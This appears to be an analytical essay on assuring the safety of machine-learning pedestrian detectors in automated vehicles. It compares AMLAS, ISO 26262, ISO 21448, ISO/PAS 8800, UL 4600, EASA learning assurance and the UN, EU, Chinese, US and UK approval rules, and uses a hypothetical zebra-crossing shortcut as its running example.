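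In the scoping stage, engineers start with the safety requirements that the vehicle's hazard analysis assigns to the component. These are not yet written in terms of networks or scores. For the detector, the requirement might be to report anyone in the road within 40 metres, in the right position, by day and by night. If a radar also detects people, the detector's requirement can be weaker. Engineers using AMLAS assume that the hazard analysis is correct, which must be proved in the safety case for the whole car.

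At the requirements stage, engineers must always set measurable requirements for performance and for robustness, which means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a stop-sign detector. It must detect a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They convert these limits into a minimum of 0.90 on mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false detections and position errors. The detector must reach that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. Because a combined score can hide a failure on one of the three limits, the engineers must also show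 that 0.90 is high enough to guarantee all of them.

In the data stage, engineers check that the data are relevant to where the system will be used, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which make 16,856 combinations. Engineers look for combinations with no data and justify any they leave unfilled. They also set aside verification data that the developers never see.

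The developers then train several candidate networks, pick one using internal tests, and record the reasons for their design choices. In the verification stage, people independent of the developers test the chosen network on the hidden data, formally prove properties of it, or both. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof about tiny pixel changes shows little about how a network performs in rain. In the deployment stage, engineers install the network in the car, test the car in realistic scenarios, and design it to tolerate expected errors.

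For the pedestrian detector, the six stages might produce the following evidence, each with a doubt that could defeat it:

| Stage | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Hazard analysis; description of the car and the town | The analysis relies on radar to find people the camera misses, but heavy spray blinds both |
| Requirements | Expert review of the detection rate and the range of conditions | The conditions include lighting and weather but not the road surface |
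| Data | Counts of recorded people by lighting and location | Many people appear at night and many away from crossings, but few in both conditions at once |
| Training | Log of design choices; scores of the candidate networks | The network with the best average score relies most on stripes |
| Verification | Results on the hidden images | The hidden images come from the same main streets as the training data |
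| Deployment | Scenario tests of the whole car; plan for tolerating errors | The detector misses the same person in many frames in a row |

The deployment defeater is easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car can compensate for errors in single frames by taking the majority result from several. If a detector misses a person in 5 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, it will miss the person in at least three frames out of five only about once in 860 cases. But the zebra-crossing detector misses people on bare asphalt because there are no stripes, which is also true in the next frame, so all five frames are likely to be wrong together and taking the majority result will help very little.

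AMLAS's only firm requirement about internals is that the car must monitor the model's internal states as well as its outputs to detect errors during operation. A monitor that reads activations could meet this requirement without any feature inspection. AMLAS treats interpretability as a "soft constraint", which engineers should make a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome. The company could make that link by requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of night detections depend on road markings. The verification team would then have to test this by intervening on the activations or removing the markings from the images.

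### A complete AMLAS case

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS from beginning to end for SMIRK, their pedestrian emergency-braking system, and produced all 34 of the documents, datasets and other items it calls for. They limited the setting to a simulated single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The detector on its own reported too many pedestrians who were not there. About half of these false detections were pyramids that the testers had placed in the road, and most of the others were children whose position the detector had marked too loosely. Borg and colleagues therefore added a run-time guard that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. On the verification data, the results were as follows:

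| | Limit | Detector alone | With the guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| People missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The guard rejected every pyramid, but it also rejected many pedestrians, nearly all of them men. With the guard, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 in about 69,300 images of men, but only from 74 to 87 in the same number of images of women. According to the safety case, the component met all its requirements, including one to detect people whatever their appearance. The difference between men and women is a strong reason to doubt this. The simulator offers only a few types of pedestrian, so a single male figure that the guard classed as unusual might account for most of the misses. Checking the rejected images would probably show whether it did.

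All the evidence that SMIRK's networks met their requirements came from tests, and the networks produce no explanations of their outputs. A team can therefore complete AMLAS without inspecting any learned features. SMIRK's simulated road provides weak evidence of whether skipping this inspection would be wise in a city. The simulated images contain only what a script puts in them, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the variety of objects the detector learns to reject. A network trained on these images might treat almost any upright shape in front of a green field as a person.

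### Why a good score should mean good performance

A safety case that cites a test score relies on a further claim, that a component with this score will perform well enough on the road. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, ask what would justify that claim. They describe the component's task as a contract. If certain assumptions $A$ hold, such as dry weather and a limit of 50 km/h, the component delivers a guarantee $G$, such as detecting anyone within 40 metres, with a probability above $p$. A measurement $E$ on a test set $S$ is good evidence if reaching a target score $e$ implies that the component fulfils the contract:

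$$E(S)>e\;\Rightarrow\;P(G\mid A)>p$$

Suppose the company needs $p$ to be 99 per cent. The zebra-crossing detector finds 99.5 per cent of pedestrians in the test set. If people crossing at night away from zebra crossings are five times as common on the road as in the test set, it finds only 97.5 per cent of real pedestrians. The detector then falls short of the requirement, even though the company measured its test score correctly.

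Burton and colleagues break the implication down into four claims, each of which needs its own support:

- The test set can reveal the faults that would break the guarantee. For the detector, it must include people on bare asphalt at night.
- The test set represents the conditions in which the car will operate, including how common each one is.
- The score is closely related to the performance required. An average over all images is a poor choice if it can rise by day while performance falls at night.
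- The result extends to inputs that nobody has tested, even if nobody knows what might cause a failure there.

Extending the result to untested inputs is the hardest of these to justify. A random sample of real traffic would justify it through the $3/n$ bound, but developers rarely collect test images that way. Burton and colleagues also apply the four claims to a method that searches exhaustively for adversarial perturbations around each chosen image, but they find it unclear how its results relate to performance on the road.

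They then inspected the network's features to look for a weakness that a test score might not reveal. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and found ten channels that respond mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. On 383 photographs from Munich, each channel was active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases. When they masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian, the figure fell to between 5 and 25 per cent. They concluded that a test set may fail to reveal an "undue focus on lower body", so the company should reconsider whether its test images can expose problems with partly hidden people.

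The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers had selected the channels for responding to lower bodies, so a drop after masking was expected. They do not report how many masked pedestrians the network missed, and in their example photograph it still detects a woman whose lower half is hidden. The mask also covers some of the road around the legs, so a channel that responded to zebra stripes could have been mistaken for one that responds to legs. The finding is a good reason to test the network on people standing behind parked cars, and the results would be the evidence for the safety case.

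Burton and colleagues focus mainly on the network's behaviour and data, and make a separate claim about the training process. They examine the network's internals to check whether a behavioural measurement has missed something.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation of a network needs the same scrutiny as a test score. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template for arguing that a model is interpretable enough for a particular purpose. The argument must show that engineers used the right method, in the right context and format. The context includes who receives the explanation, when and where.

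The right explanation method gives the audience the information it needs and is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model works. Ward and Habli warn that an explanation can mislead even if it closely matches the model's outputs. It may not capture what causes the outputs, several quite different explanations may match equally well, and a slight change to the input may produce a different explanation.

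Applying the template to the pedestrian detector shows why a heat map is weaker evidence than an intervention. Suppose the claim is that an assessor can tell, before the car's release, whether night detections depend on stripes. A heat map is the wrong method, because it cannot separate a pedestrian's feet from the stripes. An intervention on the activations is much closer to the right one. The company would have to repeat it after each retraining to meet the condition about time. As for format, "the detector loses 470 of 1,000 people" is more useful to an assessor than a list of activation values.

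Ward and Habli's example is a system from DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease with two networks. One converts a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and the other uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and referral. Doctors work through similar steps, so they can check the map before they accept the diagnosis. Ward and Habli count this as transparency of the system, although nobody has interpreted either network. The map is much like the list of detected objects in a modular driving system. It lets a doctor catch some errors, but the doctor cannot tell from it whether the first network has learned to rely on a mark left by one make of scanner.

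Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing such maps by showing them to clinicians without the diagnosis. This would show whether people can read the format, but not whether the explanation is faithful. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* applies explanation methods to a system that helps doctors take patients off mechanical ventilators. It concludes that these methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety. That seems right for cars too, because even a faithful explanation does not show how often a detector misses people.

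### What the road-vehicle standards ask for

The main road-vehicle standards do not require a manufacturer to identify the features its network has learned. Of these, ISO/PAS 8800, the newest one written specifically for AI, puts the most emphasis on a network's internals.

| Standard | Evidence demanded | Place given to the trained network's internals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262:2018 | Hazard analysis, traced requirements, and reviews and tests that become stricter with the risk | None specific to learned features |
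| ISO 21448:2022 | Tests of known hazardous scenarios, a search for unknown ones, and an estimate of the remaining risk | Requires an analysis of causes; leaves the method open |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | An argument for the AI system, with its requirements, data, tests and safety analysis | Lists explainability as a safety-related property; requires cause-and-effect analysis; leaves the method open |
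| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Safe design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system | Prescribes no inspection method |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole vehicle | Leaves the choice of evidence to the manufacturer |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and how easily somebody could control it. In SMIRK's hazard analysis, a missed pedestrian has very high severity, but the driver can still brake. Needless emergency braking is slightly less severe, but the driver can do almost nothing about it. In a driverless taxi nobody can brake, so the rating for a missed pedestrian would be much worse.

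The zebra-crossing detector has no malfunction in this sense, because the computer runs the trained network as its developers intended. Its weakness falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. Engineers must test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, then judge whether the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is small enough. A person on bare asphalt at night is an unknown hazardous scenario until the developers identify it, and feature inspection has no preferred status under ISO 21448 as a way of doing so.

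ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It concentrates on machine learning but leaves out "the details of any specific AI methods", including deep neural networks. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the specification applies to the AI system and its models, and engineers decide which other parts of the vehicle stay under ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the work as starting with a safety argument and a set of requirements, then moving on to data and model development. Engineers should derive the requirements partly from weaknesses that appear in operation. For example, if the car detects a pedestrian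 late, they should add a new requirement.

How much explanation the standards demand depends partly on interpretation. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi et al., 2026) grades each demand for explanation in AMLAS and the three ISO documents on malfunctions, intended function and AI as hard, soft or a gap. ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to analyse the causal chain behind a failure, and lists counterfactual analysis, which examines what would have happened if something had been different, among the available techniques. The paper interprets "causal" strictly, to mean that engineers have to change the suspected cause and observe the effect, and that a correlation is not enough.

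Under this reading, a probe that only detects stripes in the activations would not be enough, but an intervention that removes the stripes from the activations would be. The company could also meet the requirement with a behavioural test, by painting the stripes out of the images and counting the missed pedestrians. So even on the strictest reading, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for experiments on causes but does not require them to be done inside the network. A less strict assessor might accept a reasoned account of how unbalanced night recordings led to missed pedestrians.

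*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies another gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which it says assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component. It argues that this assumption does not hold for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a person. For the pedestrian detector, the conversion would need figures for how often people step into the road, how often the detector misses them, and how often another part of the car prevents the collision. If the company guesses these figures, the car can still be too dangerous even when the detector meets its target.

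*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for vehicles that use large language models. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on whether a model's aims match human values. A carmaker may also buy the language model from another company and have no access to its internals. The carmaker could then test the model and add safeguards around it, but could not inspect its features and might not be able to examine its training data.

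ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 apply to the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing cars that drive themselves in at least some conditions. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, which recommended combining qualitative and quantitative arguments and showing that the system is safer than an average human driver. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case and lists many topics it must address, but does not prescribe particular technologies or design methods. A manufacturer could cite an intervention on learned features in a UL 4600 safety case, and an assessor could ask why a safety case doesn't include one. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

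### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers trace conventional software from requirements to code, but they cannot do this for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore proposed "learning assurance", which requires applicants to show that they found and corrected errors in the data and the training process, and that the model performs well on new inputs and tolerates disturbances. Like AMLAS, it emphasises data management, training and independent verification.

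EASA gives explanation a more definite role than AMLAS does and distinguishes between audiences. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand how the model produces its results, both during development and after an incident. Pilots and other users need timely, suitably detailed explanations while they work. Ward and Habli's conditions of time, audience and format are similar. The applicant still chooses the methods, so EASA does not require a complete account of a network's learned features. If a runway detector relies on approach lights, an engineer might discover this by inspecting its learned features, or by dimming the lights in a set of test images and checking whether the detector still finds the runway.

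*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an early EASA concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which machine learning assists a human. It also mentions an aerospace research group's report with recommendations on interpretability, robustness and run-time assurance. In 2024 EASA extended its guidance to Level 2, in which people and AI work as a team. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards formal rules.

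A driverless taxi would fall under Level 3, the category of more autonomous systems that EASA left for later guidance. A pilot who sees that a runway detector is relying on approach lights can ignore its output and look out of the window. A driverless taxi has no driver to read such an explanation, so engineers and assessors would have to find a similar weakness in its pedestrian detector before release.

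## What vehicle regulators accept as evidence

Most technical standards are voluntary, so each country's law determines what a manufacturer has to prove. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car. A government authority examines the documents and some sample vehicles, and its approval covers every vehicle built to the same design. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall later. As of early December 2026, none of the main rules for driverless cars appears to require anyone to find out what a driving network has learned.

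### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that negotiators developed the two in parallel to keep the technical requirements the same. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals, and the GTR falls under a 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement should begin the process of putting all or part of a GTR into national law. A member that decides it cannot must give the forum its reasons in writing.

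Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

The new rules require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, credible test environments and a safety case, and to monitor and report how its cars perform after release. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

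A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find and deal with hazards throughout a vehicle's life. Auditing it is a form of design review. If the company with the zebra-crossing detector had no procedure for checking whether its night recordings were balanced, an auditor could discover that without examining the network.

The manufacturer chooses the scenarios for the safety case and defends the choice. According to UNECE's *ADS*, a proposed correction to the guidance on the rules, the manufacturer must describe how its selection covers the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the car will encounter. An annex lists typical behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. These categories are open to dispute. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that in May the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road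 users, and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark and does not presume that any one approach is best. The choice of approach could decide whether the zebra-crossing detector passes. A car that misses some pedestrians might still do better than human drivers on overall crash rates if it rarely hits other vehicles. But if the company compares responses in individual scenarios, the car should fail wherever it misses someone a careful driver would easily have seen.

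### What a confirmatory test can catch

An authority does not have to accept the manufacturer's results. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers confirmatory testing, in which an authority checks the manufacturer's claims with its own tests. How much the authority learns from these tests depends on how it chooses them.

Suppose again that 1 per cent of pedestrian crossings happen at night away from zebra crossings, and that the detector misses half of the people there and nobody elsewhere. If the authority draws 20 crossings at random, the probability of seeing at least one miss is

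$$1-(1-0.005)^{20}\approx 0.10$$

If the authority instead runs five tests at night on bare asphalt, each with a different pedestrian, the probability is $1-0.5^5$, or about 97 per cent. Knowing which conditions to suspect therefore helps the authority much more than running a few extra tests. It could learn this from an accident elsewhere, or from the manufacturer's feature inspection if the manufacturer had done one and disclosed the result.

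A new UN task force on exchanging scenario-related information could help companies and authorities learn from accidents elsewhere. If one company's car fails to detect a pedestrian on an unmarked road, other companies and authorities could add that scenario to their tests. The task force will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the forum's documents.

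Authorities may also disagree about how to check some requirements. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the list includes requirements with no specific provision for assessing them and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The United Kingdom asked whether the forum should keep the assessment chapter, align it with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

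### Machine learning in the UN rules

The UN rules apply to the driving system as a whole, whether or not it uses machine learning. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, calls this approach technology-neutral in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). The summaries of the draft guidance cover topics such as operational design domains, simulation, safety cases and confirmatory tests, but do not mention machine learning. The guidance could not add a duty to inspect networks, because its purpose, according to the draft of 15 May, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), is to support the requirements without introducing new obligations. The forum may adopt the final version in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

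On 19 December 2025, during negotiations on the draft GTR, *ADS* (2025), by the suppliers' association CLEPA and the international vehicle manufacturers' association OICA, clarified an earlier statement on the use of AI. The UN working party approved the draft the following month.

In October 2026 Japan proposed a process for dealing with end-to-end driving systems. The proposal mentions how hard it is to see how such systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root cause of an accident. The drafting group would identify the main issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. This strongly suggests that Regulation No. 185 currently has no special requirements for end-to-end systems. Any new ones may take a while, since the group has until January 2029 to submit its final amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

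### The UN working group on AI

A separate UN group is preparing guidance on AI in vehicles. Britain and Germany proposed the group to the forum in March 2025, and the forum agreed to set it up. According to UNECE, the two countries argued that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, and warned that general AI laws might not suit the car industry. The group is to review the literature, write guidance on good practice, report back, and consider whether further work is needed.

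UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group's first consolidated draft, dates from 12 May 2026. It sorts the risks into six categories:

| Category | Example from the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Whole system | Insufficient documentation |
| Specification | A badly defined intended use |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour |
| Data management | Data that differ from those met in use |
| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage |
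| Operation | Limited detection of failures |

The zebra-crossing detector could involve almost all of these risks. The draft gives examples of how to manage each one, taken from standards, research and regulations. It lists black-box behaviour and insufficient coverage as separate risks, so a manufacturer should not assume that dealing with one also deals with the other. But the draft is a reference document, so an authority could use it to ask better questions but could not refuse approval because a manufacturer ignored it. The group plans to submit it to the forum in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

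One of the group's documents assumes that regulated safety systems do not learn while customers are driving. If a manufacturer retrains a network, it creates a new version of the system. It must validate and verify that version again, and the version needs a new assessment. This rule is sensible because retraining can change a network widely. According to UNECE, an earlier draft resolution from 2023 likewise recommended that AI software updates should not significantly change approved functions without a return to certification.

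The Netherlands proposed a lighter approach in October 2026. Manufacturers would run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would regulate these processes and would not require AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Frequent updates would become much cheaper, including those that fix a dangerous fault. But a company can follow a good process and still release a network that has begun to rely on a shortcut such as zebra stripes. The proposal would be safer if the process included a test for new shortcuts after each retraining.

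### What European authorities examine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that drive within a set area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show, both overall and for each scenario relevant to safety, that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it poses no more risk than a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

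The authority bases its decision on a package of documents, spot checks and tests. For the zebra-crossing detector, these might reveal the following:

| What the manufacturer provides | What the authority does | What it might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of all inputs and how each affects the car's behaviour | Reads the explanation | Very little, if the entry is just "camera image" |
| Evidence of how it settled the system's logic | Reviews the design methods and tools | Lopsided night recordings, if the review includes the training data |
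| Hazard analysis, test plans and results | Inspects them, on the company's premises if necessary | No tests at night away from crossings |
| Sample vehicles | Tests them on a track and in traffic, and simulates failures of individual units | A missed pedestrian, if it tests in the right place |
| A safety management system | Audits it and issues a certificate for up to three years | No procedure for investigating missed pedestrians |

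The entry on inputs is the closest the regulation comes to feature inspection. The manufacturer must describe "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour" (ADS means automated driving system). For a network that receives camera images, a literal reading would require explaining the effect of every pixel, which depends on all the other pixels, so a manufacturer will probably treat the whole camera as one variable. Even then, an authority could reasonably ask for an experiment, such as removing one camera's image and measuring the change in the planned path. The regulation does not specify any experiment of this kind.

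The documentation requirements mention learning only once. If a system uses "continuous learning algorithms", the manufacturer must document how it processes data. This requirement would not apply to the zebra-crossing detector, which finishes its training before release. The UN working group assumes that other regulated safety systems also finish training before release. The simulated failures would not expose the shortcut either, because the shortcut is not a malfunction.

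The regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and to understand how these relate to cybersecurity. It does not list machine learning as a required skill. An assessor might therefore meet these requirements and still be unable to judge whether an intervention on a network's activations was sound.

The behavioural requirements are more specific. In towns and on rural roads, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the car has to avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. The regulation also sets a limit for people and vehicles that suddenly enter the car's lane. From the values it gives, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least

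$$\text{TTC}=\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the person, and $\beta$ is its braking rate, normally 6 m/s². The delay $\rho$ before braking starts is 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another $\tau=0.3$ seconds to reach full force. At 50 km/h the limit is 1.41 seconds, or about 20 metres. This limit applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane.

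If someone steps out exactly at this limit and the zebra-crossing detector recognises them half a second late, the car travels another 7 metres before it starts to brake and hits them at about 33 km/h. A tester who sees this can fail the car without knowing anything about stripes, which is the main advantage of a behavioural rule. The regulation's list of example events includes pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the conditions that a car must recognise include the time of day and the light. A diligent authority therefore has good reason to test such crossings in different light, but the regulation does not list the two together.

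Since March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has allowed manufacturers to seek approval for unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, subject to a 30 km/h speed limit and additional tests. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for those tests. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations of each type per year in the Union.

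### China, the United States and Britain

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, also centres on safety processes and testing. It applies to cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person (Level 3) and to cars that need no such person within their design conditions (Level 4). According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers must improve safety assurance throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. China announced the standard on 4 August 2026, and it takes effect for new types of vehicle in July 2027 and for all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. Under the standard, for example, a Level 4 car in difficulty should try to stop in a safe area or at the roadside,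 but may stop in its lane if the failure is severe.

The United States supported the GTR but has not yet made it part of American law. In January, NHTSA asked for public comments on whether the tests were feasible and useful, whether they conflicted with existing American standards, how they might affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them. It did not ask specifically about learned components.

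NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. In a notice published on 31 July 2026, it proposed chapters on safety cases, safety management, testing methods and monitoring, with comments open until July 2027. The agency also plans a rulemaking on performance assessment, which could make some form of assessment compulsory. For now, federal rules do not require an American company to show any regulator a safety case before releasing the zebra-crossing detector, although NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once people are harmed.

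Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety principles on "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the British law firm Shoosmiths, describes almost the same standard in UN Regulation No. 185, which also covers normal, critical and failure scenarios.

In an October 2026 paper, the British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency discussed approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. This would affect who could inspect a driving network. A company that sells one network to several carmakers could also avoid repeating the same assessment. But the government and the agency warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Where a carmaker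 cannot see how its supplier trained the zebra-crossing detector, separate approval would work best if the authority could get this information directly from the supplier.

### Reporting after release

Manufacturers have to keep collecting evidence after approval. In October 2026, the European Commission presented UN experts with two kinds of measure for this purpose: counts of harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries, and counts of warning signs, such as near misses. Warning signs are far more common, so they give useful figures sooner.

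The Commission tested some of these warning signs on an American driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and one based on time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

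These measures may not work for a pedestrian the car has failed to detect. If the car calculates the time to collision from its own list of objects, it will not count a near miss with a pedestrian who is not on that list. The European regulation requires cars to record events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and system failures. Narrowly missing someone the car did not detect would trigger none of these. Monitoring would be more likely to reveal the shortcut if the company ran a different detector on stored camera images and looked for people the first one had missed.

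### Approval with the uncertainty left in

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines the European regulation as a response to opacity. He starts with three kinds of algorithmic opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described: companies keep systems secret, most people lack the skill to read them, and large-scale machine learning is hard for anyone to interpret. He adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a system interacts with an open physical environment.

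Eriksson identifies three changes in how regulators work. They limit where a car may drive through an operational design domain. They test how the whole system behaves in scenarios instead of examining how its components work. And they rely more on road tests and surveillance after release, which removes the boundary between testing a car and using it. He concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market, and the public become subjects in a continuing experiment.

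The arithmetic supports his point about the uncertainty. Suppose a manufacturer registers 1,500 automated taxis at the start of each year, the cap under the European scheme, and each drives 50,000 miles a year. The fleet would cover 75 million miles in its first year and 150 million in its second. It would need a little over two years without a death to reach the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show that it matches the human death rate in the United States. An authority has to approve the taxis before they drive any of those miles. Unlike the staged deployment that Bishop and colleagues proposed, the scheme does not raise the cap in response to a good safety record. The Commission lifted the cap for valet parking after new steering and braking rules and market-ready systems became available.

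However, feature inspection would not have resolved all of this uncertainty either. The additional opacity Eriksson describes would remain even if someone understood every feature of the network, because the car's safety also depends on how other road users respond to it. Aircraft remain under surveillance after certification even though engineers examine their software thoroughly. The stronger objection to the European approach is that the approval process does not require manufacturers to try to remove doubts about the network, although some could have been removed at that stage.

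Regulators have good reasons to keep their rules technology-neutral. CLEPA argues that such rules let suppliers support different functions and vehicle designs without tying them to one technical solution. Suppliers have an interest in that freedom, but it can also benefit the public. A rule that required a particular inspection method could soon be out of date, and it might lead manufacturers to choose networks that are easy to inspect over networks that drive more safely. Inspection methods are also immature. A law requiring every manufacturer to submit heat maps would have produced a lot of unreliable evidence.

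Authorities can also enforce behavioural rules with the skills they have. A technical service can establish on a test track whether a car hits a dummy, and the manufacturer can repeat the test. If the law instead required a network to be free of harmful shortcuts, the authority would need access to the weights, specialists who could examine them, and a way to decide when the examination was thorough enough, which no inspection method yet provides.

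A technology-neutral rule could still require more than test scores, such as having manufacturers look for conditions that detection wrongly depends on, explain how they searched, and show what happened when they changed those conditions. The company with the zebra-crossing detector could comply by intervening on the network's activations or by painting out the stripes, and a manufacturer of a modular system could use the same kinds of test on its perception module. An authority could check the result with a dummy on an unmarked road at night.
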